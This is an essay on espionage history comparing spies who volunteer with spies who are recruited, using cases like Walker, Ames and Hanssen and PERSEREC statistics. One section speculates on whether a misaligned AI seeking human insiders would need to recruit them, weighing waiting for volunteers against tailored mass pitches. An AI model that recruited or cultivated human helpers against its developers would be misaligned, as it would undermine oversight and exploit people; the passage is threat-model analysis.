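# Spies who volunteer, spies who are recruited, and whether a misaligned AI would need to recruit

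## What walk-ins, volunteers and recruited sources are

Intelligence services learn many of other countries' secrets from people who already have access to them. Some agree to help only after an officer has spent months getting to know them. Others volunteer, as John Walker, an American sailor, did in Washington in October 1967.

Walker was then a chief warrant officer in the US Navy, on watch duty at the headquarters of the Atlantic Fleet's submarine force in Norfolk, Virginia. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2010), a bar he had opened in South Carolina had left him short of money, and driving a cab had not made up the difference. At work he photocopied a secret key list, which gave the following month's settings for an American encryption machine, the KL-47, and put the copy in his pocket. The next day he drove to Washington, walked into the Soviet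 Embassy and asked to see someone from security. He said he wanted to earn money.

Boris Solomatin headed the Washington station of the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence and security service. He had reason to suspect a trap because the FBI watched the embassy constantly. But another spy had already supplied papers from the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and Walker's list matched their markings and format. Solomatin talked with Walker alone for two hours, which no KGB station chief had done before with a prospective spy. Walker left hidden in a car, with a few thousand dollars. In some accounts he began spying in 1968, but in Crime Library's *Boris Solomatin Interview*, Solomatin said the visit was in October 1967, a date he could never forget. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985.

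### The terms

A source is a person who secretly gives an intelligence service information or help. "Agent" means the same thing, though the word has caused confusion. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, an article in the CIA's journal, Burkett (2013) notes that the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American service of the Second World War, used "agent" both for its own officers and for the people they recruited. The officer who recruits or runs a source is a case officer. An insider is a person with authorized access to an organization's secrets, systems or premises. Walker was an insider until he retired from the navy in 1976. Services also use sources who are not insiders, such as the drivers, neighbours and friends of the people who interest them.

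A volunteer offers help before anyone has approached them. A walk-in is a volunteer who approaches a service's embassy or officers, in person or by letter, telephone or internet, though usage varies. In Mark Reagan's *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (2014), a compilation of mostly official American definitions, "volunteer" is the broader term and includes call-ins, write-ins, "virtual walk-ins" and people who ask for political asylum. In one reference work that Reagan quotes, "walk-in" means only someone who comes to a service's premises. According to the same work, the KGB preferred the term self-recruited agents, and counted Walker, Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI among the best of them.

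A recruited source, by contrast, is a person whom a service, a friend or a relative approached first. Intelligence officers also use "recruit" to mean gaining control of a source, regardless of who made the first approach. The US Defense Department defines recruitment as a "deliberate and calculating effort to gain control of an individual" and to induce that person to supply information or carry out tasks. In this sense a service can recruit someone who has just volunteered, and officers have taken credit for doing so. Solomatin received the Order of the Red Banner for recruiting Walker. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer who dealt with Ames at the embassy in Washington, is described in the subtitle of his memoir as the man who recruited Hanssen and Ames. The word "recruited" in a spy's biography therefore does not show who made the first approach.

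Under some American definitions, a service can also recruit someone who is unwitting, meaning unaware that the government is involved. An unwitting helper does a task without knowing whom or what it serves. A volunteer, by contrast, has to offer help to somebody, and so has at least a belief about who that is.

### The recruitment cycle and what a volunteer changes

Case officers learn recruitment as a cycle, which Burkett divides into six steps. The officer first spots people who could supply something that analysts or policymakers need. He assesses whether a candidate has the necessary access, and begins to work out the person's motives and weaknesses. Next he develops a relationship, often through small favours such as help with a visa, and then through small requests. Getting a first piece of nonpublic information, of which the classic example is an office's internal telephone directory,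 makes the next request easier. He then makes the proposal, or "pitch". After that he trains the source and handles him through meetings, tasks and debriefings. Finally, he passes the source to a colleague or breaks off contact. Other versions divide the work differently, and one in Reagan's compilation adds a stage of testing after recruitment. Joseph Wippl, who spent 35 years at the CIA, estimated that of every ten agents recruited, eight lose their access or tire of the work, one becomes a problem and one is productive, perhaps for decades. His estimate is a rule of thumb, and it does not distinguish volunteers from other agents.

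With a walk-in, an intelligence service skips the early stages of the recruitment cycle. Nobody had to spot or cultivate Walker, who made the proposal himself and brought a sample. He still needed handling, so Solomatin's deputy, Oleg Kalugin, spent weeks driving around the Washington area to find places where Walker could leave documents and pick up cash.

The officer must still assess a walk-in, which is harder because he has to do it quickly and with a stranger. In a lecture to his officers, *Work With Walk-ins*, Ivan Serov (1962), the head of Soviet military intelligence (the GRU), said it was misleading to think such cases were easy just because the officer didn't have to seek the person out. The officer still had to establish the visitor's motives, access and honesty, and the opposing service might have sent him.

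Much of the work of developing a walk-in also comes after the first contact. Serov describes a man he calls M, who came into a Soviet embassy in Europe and said that he worked at an important military site, needed money and had no sympathy for the Soviet Union. He produced a genuine NATO document. M wanted a purely commercial arrangement, one item at a time and on his own initiative, and the GRU agreed. Over the following meetings, the case officer took an interest in M's family and home life, learned exactly what his job was and where he lived, and set up signals that either man could use to call a meeting. M became a regular supplier and, gradually, what Serov calls "a real agent". Serov tells the story to warn officers who thought they could recruit a visitor on the spot.

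The Ames case suggests how much can depend on this later work. In 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet Embassy in Washington to avoid bankruptcy. He planned a single sale, for $50,000, of information about sources the CIA suspected of being double agents. In Burkett's telling, Cherkashin paid him and then asked how the KGB could protect him without knowing who inside it might report him to the CIA. Ames wrote out a list of nearly every CIA source in the Soviet Union. The story comes from Cherkashin's memoir, and he had an obvious interest in exaggerating his own role. If the story is roughly right, though, Ames had not planned to sell the most valuable information he gave the KGB.

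A service that accepts a volunteer doesn't get to choose the person. OSS instructors told their students to survey the possible agents and put quality first, since a bad agent could endanger a whole organization. Serov describes another visitor, D, who worked at an important military establishment in a NATO country and brought in two Top Secret documents. D was also an ardent gambler in heavy debt. He missed appointments, came to meetings drunk and threatened to stop unless the officers paid him large sums. A recruiter with a free choice would not have wanted him, but the GRU kept him on because the documents were very valuable.

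### Cases that are hard to count

To count how many spies volunteer, a researcher has to decide who approached whom in each case. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, did this for nearly all of 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences, and found more volunteers than recruits in each of three periods. This distinction works well enough for a man like Walker, but the classification of some others depends on which account the researcher reads.

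Accounts differ on whether Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer, volunteered or was recruited. He had become disillusioned with the Soviet government, particularly after its tanks crushed the Prague Spring in 1968. According to a writer in *The Spectator*, Gordievsky tried to signal to Western intelligence, while serving in Copenhagen, that he might be willing to work for it. MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, spotted him with Danish help but took time to respond because it feared he was a plant. Foy (2019), in a review of *The Spy and the Traitor*, Ben Macintyre's book on the case, writes that MI6 recruited Gordievsky in 1973, and does not mention a signal. In Foy's account, a friend who had defected mentioned Gordievsky's disillusionment, MI6 marked him as a person of interest, and an MI6 officer, Richard Bromhead, visited him. Gordievsky later told Bromhead that he had not reported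 their meeting to the KGB.

A researcher using the review would record the spy as a recruit, while one using the magazine could record a volunteer. Both accounts may be true. A person who signals and waits has made a sort of offer, but it has no effect unless the other side notices and approaches them. After that, the case looks much like an ordinary recruitment.

A different difficulty arises when a volunteer recruits other people. By the summer of 1975, Walker had an old navy friend, the radioman Jerry Whitworth, collecting material for him. He also recruited his brother Arthur, who owed him money, and in 1983 his son Michael, a sailor on the aircraft carrier Nimitz. He had tried to recruit his daughter Laura in 1979 but failed. The KGB did not want him to bring in others. At a meeting in Casablanca in 1977, his Soviet contact denounced him for recruiting a new agent, and Walker promised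 to bring in no more, but he broke that promise when he recruited Michael.

Herbig counts people brought in by a friend or relative as recruits, which is reasonable because someone approached them first. By that rule, the Walker ring had one volunteer and three recruits. But no Soviet officer picked out any of the four, and the three recruits would probably never have spied for Moscow if the volunteer had not walked into the embassy. Friends or relatives recruited 30 of the 87 recruits in Herbig's data. The data do not separate friends and relatives who had themselves volunteered from those who were acting for a service, so 30 is only an upper limit on the number of cases like Whitworth's.

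A solicited volunteer is a person who answers a public invitation addressed to nobody in particular. Official definitions differ on whether such a person is a walk-in. A CIA lexicon in Reagan's compilation limits the term to individuals who offer their services unsolicited, while the FBI's wording requires only that the offer be voluntary. Someone who replies to an advertisement is therefore a walk-in only under the FBI's definition.

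The case of Hassan Abujihaad comes close to this. Around October 2000, while serving as a signalman on a US destroyer, he began writing to the website of Azzam Publications, a jihadist publisher in London. He ordered videos and expressed enthusiasm for terrorist tactics. A later raid on the house of the site's founder turned up a disk with the plan for a naval battle group, including Abujihaad's ship, to sail from California to the Persian Gulf. In 2008 an American jury convicted Abujihaad of disclosing classified information, and he received a ten-year sentence. Herbig places him among the volunteers who used the internet to make contact, and her account doesn't mention anyone at the site asking him for naval secrets. But the site had been promoting its cause to anyone who could read English. In effect, it had already done some of the work a case officer does to develop a source, and it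 left visitors to propose helping.

### Misaligned AI and the need to recruit

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It might want human help with tasks it could not do alone, such as those that require an insider's access or someone physically present. If the most useful helpers tend to volunteer, would the AI need to recruit?

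The experience of intelligence services does not transfer directly to a misaligned AI, because volunteers are useful partly for the work they save, and an AI may be able to do that work easily. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), by the American policy group SCSP, argues that AI can manage hundreds of conversations with potential recruits at once and fit each pitch to the target's grievances. The paper describes a tool for human case officers, not a system acting against its developers. If a misaligned AI could do the same, volunteers would save it little time.

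A misaligned AI might be safer waiting for volunteers than approaching strangers. A stranger may refuse and report the approach to the authorities, which is why the OSS taught its recruiters to leave themselves a way out. A volunteer takes on much of that risk by making the first offer. An AI that approached nobody might still gain recruited sources, because volunteers can recruit their friends and relatives, as Walker did against the KGB's wishes.

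## How many known spies volunteered

Most Americans known to have spied since 1947 made the first approach themselves. In Herbig's data, 120 of the 207 people (58%) whose first contact she could classify were volunteers. Among those who handed over any information, the share falls to about half, probably a little less, because the authorities stopped many volunteers at their first attempt.

### The American cases

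The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the US Defense Department set up in 1986 because of the Walker case, keeps a database of Americans who committed espionage or tried to. Herbig's report is the fourth to draw on it. The 209 people in it include some who defected, died or received immunity before a trial, and some who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, provided there was clear evidence against them. Coders used a codebook and worked from press accounts, biographies and other open sources. Herbig grouped the cases by the year the spying began, not the year of arrest. She used only counts and percentages because 209 cases are too few for more elaborate statistics.

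| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | All periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |
| First approach known | 67 | 74 | 66 | 207 |
| Volunteered | 34 (51%) | 47 (64%) | 39 (59%) | 120 (58%) |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 26 (39%) | 15 (20%) | 16 (24%) | 57 (28%) |
| Recruited by a friend or relative | 7 (10%) | 12 (16%) | 11 (17%) | 30 (14%) |
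| Caught before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 |

The last column adds up Herbig's figures for the three periods, and the percentages are shares of the people whose first approach is known.

Foreign services found and approached only 57 of these people, little more than a quarter. Friends and relatives recruited the other 30 recruits, and foreign services may not have found those friends and relatives either. In *Espionage by the Numbers*, an analysis of a similar database at the Defense Security Service, Fischer wrote that most such friends and relatives had themselves volunteered, and gave the Walker and Conrad rings as examples. The Conrad example is doubtful, because Herbig codes Clyde Conrad, an American soldier in West Germany who sold secrets to Hungary, as a recruit, and does the same for Zoltan Szabo, the friend who recruited him. Still, if Fischer is broadly right, most of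 the people in Herbig's database started spying without a foreign service seeking out either them or the person who recruited them.

Herbig's table gives the method of first contact for 107 of the volunteers. Of these, 58 telephoned or walked into a foreign embassy. Another 20 went to a foreign agent, usually a military intelligence official or an attaché, and nine used a go-between. Seven used the internet, and 13 used another method, such as posting an offer. The table's percentages are lower than these counts suggest because they are shares of all offenders, including recruits. In the 1980s group, for example, 39% of all offenders approached an embassy, compared with 62% of volunteers. Embassies remained the most common choice after 1990, although the press had widely reported that the FBI watched their entrances. The internet figure is slightly uncertain because Herbig's table lists six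 people who used it since 1990 and her text gives eight, with a matching difference in the number who used other methods.

Herbig's category of volunteers also includes people who did not offer themselves to a foreign service in the way that Walker did. Seven people on her list released information to the public rather than to a foreign state, and she codes six of them as volunteers, among them the soldier Chelsea Manning. Without the seven, the share of volunteers since 1990 would be 56% instead of 59%. She also counts John Reece Roth, a retired physics professor who ran a laboratory at the University of Tennessee and whom nobody recruited. He insisted on letting a Chinese and an Iranian student work on drone technology for the US Air Force after others had warned him that this was illegal, and he sent related documents to professional contacts in China. He received four years in prison.

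### What changed between editions

Earlier counts gave volunteers a somewhat larger majority. The first edition of the PERSEREC study, Wood and Wiskoff's *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (1992), covered 117 people. *Espionage*, an article that used the same number of cases, counted 73 volunteers among the 116 it could classify, or 63%. Fischer's figure, for cases up to 1998, was 87 of 140, or 62%. The second PERSEREC edition, Herbig and Wiskoff's *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (2002), found 94 volunteers among 148, or 64%. Herbig and Wiskoff also mention a 1988 study by Sandia, an American national laboratory, for the Department of Energy. It put the rate at 70% for 111 cases of espionage against the United States or its allies, but they complain that it presented few data to support its findings.

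These results agree closely partly because they cover many of the same people. Comparing the 2002 and 2017 editions is more informative, because in the years between them the authorities uncovered spies who had been at work for decades. The database had grown to 173 people by the third edition, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008), and to 209 by the fourth.

The effect is clearest in the 1980s. Herbig and Wiskoff knew of only six Americans whom foreign services had recruited in that decade, while the 2017 table has 15. The number of volunteers rose only from 45 to 47, so their share for the decade fell from 70% to 64%.

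The list of names in the 2017 edition suggests the reason. Twelve people on it began spying before 1990 but are listed as arrested in September 2001 or later, too late for the 2002 edition to analyze. Eleven were recruits, of whom six worked for Cuba, four for China and one for Israel. They include Ana Montes, who by Herbig's dates spied for Cuba for 21 years, and Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, a married couple who did so for 29. The one volunteer had approached Yemen.

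Twelve cases are a small sample, and several may be connected, since half involved Cuban intelligence. But they suggest that the spies who stay hidden longest are disproportionately recruits. If so, any count made today will overstate the share of volunteers in recent decades.

### Volunteers who failed at once

Volunteering is a dangerous way to start spying. Edwin Moore retired from the CIA in 1973 and took ten boxes of documents with him. In 1976 he threw a bundle of them, with a note, over the wall of a residence for Soviet embassy staff in Washington. A Soviet employee thought the packet might be a bomb and gave it unopened to the police, who arrested Moore at the place he had named for the exchange. In 1985 Michael Tobias, a sailor who had stolen cryptographic code cards, telephoned the US Secret Service and tried to sell them back, apparently because he assumed from its name that the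 agency dealt in secrets.

Both men count as volunteers in the PERSEREC data, though neither gave a foreign government anything. To learn how intelligence services get their secrets, one should leave such people out. Herbig's tables don't report volunteers and recruits separately for those who passed information, but they do allow a lower limit. Authorities caught 54 people before they passed anything. Suppose that all 54 were volunteers. Then 66 of the 120 volunteers succeeded, alongside all 87 recruits, and volunteers made up 66 of 153 successful spies, or 43%. (The calculation leaves out two people whose first approach is unknown, and assumes that both of them passed information, as the two unclassified people in the 2002 edition did.)

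The assumption is extreme but not far from the truth. Herbig and Wiskoff name the 39 people in their edition whom the authorities had intercepted, and 36 of them were volunteers. Overall, 38% of volunteers failed at the first attempt, compared with 6% of recruits. Fischer reports almost the same rates, nearly 40% and 7%. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 53% of those who did pass information were volunteers.

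That last figure needs updating for the spies found since, and combining the two editions allows this for most of the period. The 2002 list contains six interceptions from before 1980 and 29 from the 1980s, the same totals as in the 2017 table. If these are the same people, which seems very likely, then 32 of the 35 were volunteers, and the share of volunteers among successful spies can be calculated for both periods. The 2002 edition identifies only four of the 19 interceptions since 1990, all four volunteers, so only a range can be calculated for those years.

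| Period in which spying began | Volunteers among all known offenders | Volunteers among those who passed information |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 34 of 67 (51%) | 28 of 61 (46%) |
| 1980–1989 | 47 of 74 (64%) | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| 1990–2015 | 39 of 66 (59%) | 20 to 35 of 47 (43–74%) |
| All periods | 120 of 207 (58%) | 69 to 84 of 153 (45–55%) |

Many more Americans volunteered to spy in the 1980s than before, but most of the additional volunteers failed. The increase disappears almost completely when only successful spies are counted. Herbig and Wiskoff suggest calling the 1980s "the decade of the unsuccessful spy".

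The 2017 edition's list of names could narrow the wide range for the last period. It codes each person as a volunteer or a recruit and prints the recipient in bold if the person transmitted information, although plain-text copies of the report lose the bold type. If the 15 unidentified interceptions followed the older pattern, about 14 of them were volunteers, and the share for all periods would be 46%. But the pattern may have changed. Two recruits on the list, Stewart Nozette and Robert Hoffman, were arrested less than seven weeks after they began, which suggests that the authorities caught them early too. Stings in which an undercover officer makes the first approach would also add to the number of intercepted recruits. The best guess is that volunteers make up a little under half of known spies, though the share could be slightly over half.

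Volunteers are still the largest group. Even in the extreme case where everyone intercepted was a volunteer, 66 volunteers would have passed information, compared with 57 people recruited by foreign services and 30 recruited by friends or relatives.

Volunteers also made up a smaller share of the people who spied for longer. In the 2002 data, they were 20 of the 30 people who passed information for less than a year (67%), 25 of the 48 who did so for one to five years (52%), and 13 of the 31 who did so for more than five years (42%). Foreign services had recruited just as many people in this last group, so volunteers who got through the early period could keep spying for years.

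The manner of approach doesn't account for all of this difference. The 39 intercepted people had a median age of 24, against 34 for those who succeeded. Most were junior servicemen with a high-school education, and 37 had been trying to sell Defense Department information. A young sailor with little of value to offer and no idea how to deliver it might have failed even if recruited, though a foreign service would have had little reason to recruit him. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute the recruits' success partly to recruiters taking time to assess people and choosing those with access to the most desirable secrets.

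### Spies who never became known

Removing failed volunteers corrects for one bias in the data, but another remains because an unclassified database cannot include spies who have not been publicly identified. Herbig and Wiskoff say that government records contain more cases than their own files, and that the authorities have sometimes identified a spy and decided not to prosecute, often to keep information out of open court.

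How much this matters depends on whether volunteers and recruits are equally likely to become known. Let r be the chance that a recruit becomes known, divided by the chance that a volunteer does. The true ratio of volunteers to recruits is then r × 120/87. If recruits are half as likely as volunteers to become known, r is 0.5 and volunteers are 41% of all offenders, known and unknown. If recruits are twice as likely, volunteers are 73%. Volunteers lose their majority once r falls below about 0.73, and that threshold would be higher if those who passed nothing were excluded.

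Nobody knows the value of r, but the high rate of interceptions among volunteers and the eleven recruits who surfaced late both suggest that it is below 1. It has probably varied over time, because the number of public cases depends on the government's willingness to prosecute. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute the threefold rise in public cases in the 1980s partly to a policy change in the mid-to-late 1970s and to new laws on surveillance and on the handling of classified information in court. A volunteer arrested at his first attempt is probably among the easier spies to try in public, because prosecutors know what he had and can show that he meant to sell it. So when a government becomes more willing to prosecute, volunteering may appear to increase partly because more volunteers are tried.

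### Differences between groups and countries

The share of volunteers also varies with who is in the sample. In the 2002 data, 71% of the military offenders had volunteered, compared with 57% of the civilians. Among native-born Americans, 68% had volunteered and 17% had been recruited by foreign services. Among naturalized citizens, more had been recruited (46%) than had volunteered (42%).

Foreign ties made the largest difference. Herbig and Wiskoff recorded whether each person had relatives, close friends or business contacts who were not US citizens. Foreign services had recruited 27 of the 65 people with such ties (42%) and five of the 83 without known ties (6%). Such ties make people easier for a foreign service to approach. It may have no practical way to discover a disgruntled clerk who has never left his home state. If that clerk becomes a spy, he will almost certainly have volunteered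 or followed a friend.

This helps to explain why counts from different countries or decades may differ. It also limits how far the American studies apply to spies in general, since they cover only American citizens who acted against the United States and so exclude, for example, Russians who offered their services to the CIA.

European cases differ in further ways. The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) examined 70 people whom European courts convicted of espionage between 2008 and 2024. According to Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*, 47 of them had links to Russia. Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex* reports that the most common method was photography, with subjects ranging from parliament buildings to shipments of defence equipment, and that the offenders included both people who acted only once and members of networks. Photographing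 a shipment from a public road doesn't require an insider, so a service that needs only that can hire almost anyone, as Russia has done with low-level agents. A sample with many such people should contain fewer volunteers than a sample of soldiers and officials with secrets to sell.

The Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022) describes an earlier FOI study that was closer in scope to the American ones. The study covered infiltration and insider espionage between 2010 and 2021, and found 62 people in open sources, 42 of whom were convicted. Michael Jonsson, one of its two researchers, thought these were only the small visible part of the total, so the European figures, like the American ones, leave out undiscovered spies.

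### How rare volunteers are

Volunteering appears to be rare, even though volunteers make up a large share of known spies. The 120 volunteers in Herbig's data began spying over a span of almost seventy years, which is fewer than two a year. The 2002 edition lists 13 who started in the 1990s, and the United States had roughly three million active security clearances in 2000. That comes to less than one known volunteer a year for every two million clearances, and some of the volunteers had no clearance. The real number must be higher, but volunteering would still be very unusual unless the number were many times higher.

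These studies also do not measure how well recruitment works, because they leave out people who refused an approach. Foreign services may have approached a hundred people or several thousand to get their 57 American recruits. A service would need to know that number, and the risk each refusal carried, to decide whether to wait for volunteers or seek out sources.

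## Whether volunteers did more damage than recruited spies

Volunteers may have done more damage than recruited spies, but a handful of famous cases can't establish it. Most lists of the most damaging American spies include John Walker, Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who all volunteered. So did Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet engineer who was among the CIA's best sources. Government Executive's *The True Story of the Soviet Engineer Who Became a Spy*, a review of a book about Tolkachev, claims that the great human sources of the Cold War tended to be walk-ins. However, some recruited spies did damage on a similar scale.

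### Four volunteers

Walker got his access by working with the navy's encryption machines, and the key lists he sold helped the Soviets read American naval messages. He spied for nearly 18 years, though after he retired he depended on the people he had recruited for new material. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected to the United States in 1985, reportedly told the Americans that the ring had let the Soviets decipher more than a million messages. Walker's former wife reported him to the FBI, according to *Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 1997), a study of 139 Americans charged with spying.

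Ames had wider access. As the CIA's counterintelligence branch chief for Soviet operations from September 1983, he could see the details of every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers. The fullest public account of how he used this access is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). On 16 April 1985 he gave the duty officer at the Soviet Embassy in Washington an envelope addressed to the senior KGB officer there. It contained a page from an internal directory with his own name highlighted, and information on suspected double agents that he considered almost worthless but meant to sell for $50,000. The KGB paid him in May. On 13 June he handed over five to seven pounds of documents, which identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources on the Soviet Union.

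Ames spied for almost nine years, until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. In 1985 and 1986 the United States lost more than 20 operations against the Soviet Union. Edward Lee Howard, an embittered former CIA officer who was also helping the KGB, could have caused fewer than half of these losses. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that Ames's information led to the execution of at least ten sources. John Deutch, then director of the CIA, explained in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* (1995) that Ames had also put Moscow in a position to feed the Americans selected information through agents it controlled.

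Cherkashin claimed that he got these names from Ames by asking how the KGB could protect him, but Ames told investigators that nobody had prompted him or promised him more money. Ames also said he had wanted to remove the people best placed to report him, so both accounts give self-protection as his motive. If Ames was telling the truth, he volunteered the most damaging information he ever gave the KGB, and skilful handling played little part.

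Hanssen worked mainly in Soviet counterintelligence at the FBI, and he successfully volunteered three times. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he delivered a package to a GRU officer in November 1979, wrote to the KGB's Washington station in October 1985, and returned to Russian intelligence in July 1999. Because of long gaps between these periods, he was active for only a little over nine of the 21 years before his arrest in February 2001. He betrayed dozens of human sources, and the Soviets executed at least three of them. He also passed thousands of pages of classified documents, some of them on American strategy in a nuclear war. The inspector general put the cost of the second period alone at hundreds of millions of dollars.

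Tolkachev damaged the Soviet Union by spying for the CIA from a secret Moscow institute that helped design radars and missiles. He volunteered by approaching Americans at the filling station their diplomats used, and they ignored or rebuffed him four times before a letter reached the head of the CIA's station. He went on to photograph thousands of pages. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), a history based largely on CIA files, credits him with more than seven years of intelligence on Soviet military research. In 1979 the US Air Force estimated that his first year's work had saved the government roughly $2 billion, according to the text of the Government Executive review, although its headline gives $1 billion. The KGB arrested him in June 1985, probably on information from Howard, because Ames did not hand over his list of sources until a few days later. The Soviets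 shot Tolkachev the following year. *The CIA and Tolkachev vs. the KGB/SVR and Ames* (Wippl, 2010) puts him alongside Ames in a "Spies Hall of Fame".

### Recruited spies of comparable weight

The Cambridge Five were the Britons Kim Philby, Donald Maclean, Guy Burgess, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross. Taylor and Snow note that communism had attracted all five early in life, but none of them made the first approach. Soviet intelligence recruited Philby in 1934, he suggested Maclean and Burgess, and Blunt and Cairncross joined later. The first three had no government secrets to offer at the time.

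Within about ten years, they and their friends had reached some of Britain's most sensitive posts. Maclean was a diplomat in Washington, Blunt had served in MI5, the British security service, and Cairncross had worked at Bletchley Park, where the British broke German codes. Philby ran the section of MI6 that worked against Soviet intelligence. In 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet officer in Istanbul, offered to defect and identify Soviet agents in London. MI6 gave the case to Philby, who warned Moscow, and the Soviets took Volkov home before the British could reach him. Philby, a recruited spy, had stopped a volunteer who might have exposed him, much as Ames later tried to do.

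A friend from graduate school introduced Ana Montes to Cuban intelligence. Most accounts place this around 1984, which would mean she spied for about 17 years, not the 21 that Herbig's dates imply. In 1985 she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, and she later became its senior analyst on Cuba. She gave the Cubans the identities of American undercover officers. She also helped write the assessments of Cuba that American officials read, so she could mislead her own government. Whether she did as much harm as Ames depends largely on how much one thinks Cuba mattered compared with the Soviet Union.

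### What volunteering might add

One proposed advantage of volunteers is that they know what they have access to, while a recruiter has to guess. This explanation fits Tolkachev, because an American officer in Moscow had little chance of finding out which engineer in a closed institute could get radar designs. It also fits Hanssen. Before he first approached the GRU, he had spent hours in the closed file room of the FBI's New York office, reading Soviet espionage files that he had no need to see. He had identified some of the FBI's most significant Soviet sources and knew what he was selling.

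But a volunteer's knowledge of his own access helps a foreign service only if that access is good, and many volunteers were junior servicemen with little to offer. Access also changes. Walker lost his when he retired, and Ames moved in 1986 to a post in Rome with less access to CIA operations. In Cambridge, the Soviets instead chose promising people who had few secrets or none and waited for their careers to develop. This worked very well with the Cambridge Five, but they are famous because it worked. To judge the method, we would also need to know how many of the students the Soviets recruited never held an important post.

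A volunteer can also choose when to act. Hanssen chose well in 1985, when he had just left a headquarters unit with access to the FBI's most sensitive Soviet sources. In December 1991 he broke off contact as the Soviet Union was collapsing and the FBI and CIA were starting a new hunt for a mole. He chose much worse in July 1993, when he approached a GRU officer in a garage the day after his father died and identified himself as an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB. The Russians thought it was a provocation and protested to the US government, and the FBI opened an investigation that could have exposed him.

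Ames and Walker were under financial pressure, so they were less free to wait for a good moment to start spying. Ames later said he might not have started when he did if he had known the CIA would give him a polygraph the next year. He passed, but only after the examiner accepted his explanation for a deceptive response.

The third argument is that nobody has to cultivate a volunteer, so counterintelligence officers have no series of meetings to notice. Hanssen comes closest to this description. In his first two periods of spying, he dealt with the Soviets by package, letter and dead drop, a hiding place where one person leaves something for another to collect. Ames does not fit it, because he had been meeting Soviet officials since 1984. The FBI identified more than 14 meetings from May 1985 to July 1986 between him and Sergey Chuvakhin, the diplomat who carried messages and money for the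 KGB. The authorities knew about the contact but misunderstood it, because Ames was supposed to be assessing Chuvakhin as a possible source for the CIA. When he stopped filing reports, the FBI asked the CIA for them two or three times and then did not pursue the matter.

Volunteers without such a cover story may be more exposed than recruits at the start. Taylor and Snow found at least 16 Americans since 1976 who telephoned or walked into the Soviet Embassy to offer secrets and ended up dealing with the FBI. Recruitment through a friend gives counterintelligence much less to notice. Nobody had a particular reason to watch Montes and a fellow student, or a few young communists at Cambridge.

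A volunteer can hide his name from his handlers, which a recruited source normally cannot do. Of the four volunteers here, only Hanssen did so for long. Ames put his real name in his first envelope to the Soviets.

Anonymity mainly protects a spy against defectors, and the Howard case suggests that the protection is incomplete. In August 1985 Yurchenko told the CIA about a KGB source he knew only as "Robert", a former CIA employee, and from that description the CIA worked out that Robert was Howard. Hanssen gave the Russians many documents that plainly came from the FBI, so a defector who had seen them could have identified his employer, if not him. Hanssen may have gained more from the FBI's mistakes than from anonymity. FBI investigators spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer, and the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that Hanssen had escaped detection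 because of poor internal security, not because he was especially clever.

The difficulty of recruiting in Moscow partly explains the pattern on the American side. The Government Executive review names two important Soviet sources whom the CIA recruited, the diplomat Alexander Ogorodnik and the KGB officer Anatoly Filatov. The CIA recruited Ogorodnik in Bogotá and Filatov in Algiers. In Moscow, heavy surveillance left American officers few chances to cultivate anyone, so the best sources there would mostly be volunteers even if volunteers were no better than recruits.

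A spy's job probably explains more of the damage than whether he volunteered or was recruited. Ames, Hanssen and Philby all had jobs working against the service they secretly helped, so each could tell that service who was spying on it. Ames and Hanssen volunteered, while Philby was recruited. A foreign service may find it harder to recruit a serving counterintelligence officer than a student, since the officer knows the methods and would probably report the approach. If so, volunteers could be the main source of spies who already hold such jobs. The cases are consistent with this, but there are only three.

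### What a fair test would need

Suppose that Walker, Ames, Hanssen and Montes were the four most damaging American spies. Three of the four volunteered, compared with about half of all known American spies who passed information. If each place on the list were equally likely to go to a volunteer or a recruit, the list would include three or more volunteers 31% of the time. If Clyde Conrad, a recruit who sold Hungary NATO's plans for defending central Europe, is added, three of the five are volunteers, and chance alone would produce at least that many half the time. The list is very weak evidence that volunteers do more damage, even if everyone agreed on who belonged on it.

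To choose the list fairly, a researcher would have to settle on a measure of damage before looking at how each spy began, and no measure is the obvious choice. Counting deaths would put Ames at the top and leave out most of what Walker did, since his key lists would have mattered most in a war that didn't happen. The number of compromised operations depends on what one includes. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence refers to more than 20 in 1985 and 1986, while the Los Angeles Times' *Underlining a Monumental CIA Snafu*, an editorial on the committee's report, gives more than 100 for Ames's whole career.

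The damage is also hard to measure in money. The Los Angeles Times (1995) covered a dispute over whether information from agents under Soviet control had led the United States to spend billions on weapons it did not need. Arlen Specter, then chair of the Senate committee, suggested that it had. Intelligence officials replied that the Pentagon would never buy a weapon solely on the word of a Russian spy. Deutch said in a statement quoted by The Spokesman-Review that the effect had been negligible in some programmes and "measurable, but only on the margin" in others.

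Measuring damage by what spies were paid would make comparison easier, but it would bias the result. By May 1989 the KGB had paid Ames about $1.8 million and set aside another $900,000 for him. The Cambridge spies and Montes worked mainly from conviction, so they would look far less harmful than they were.

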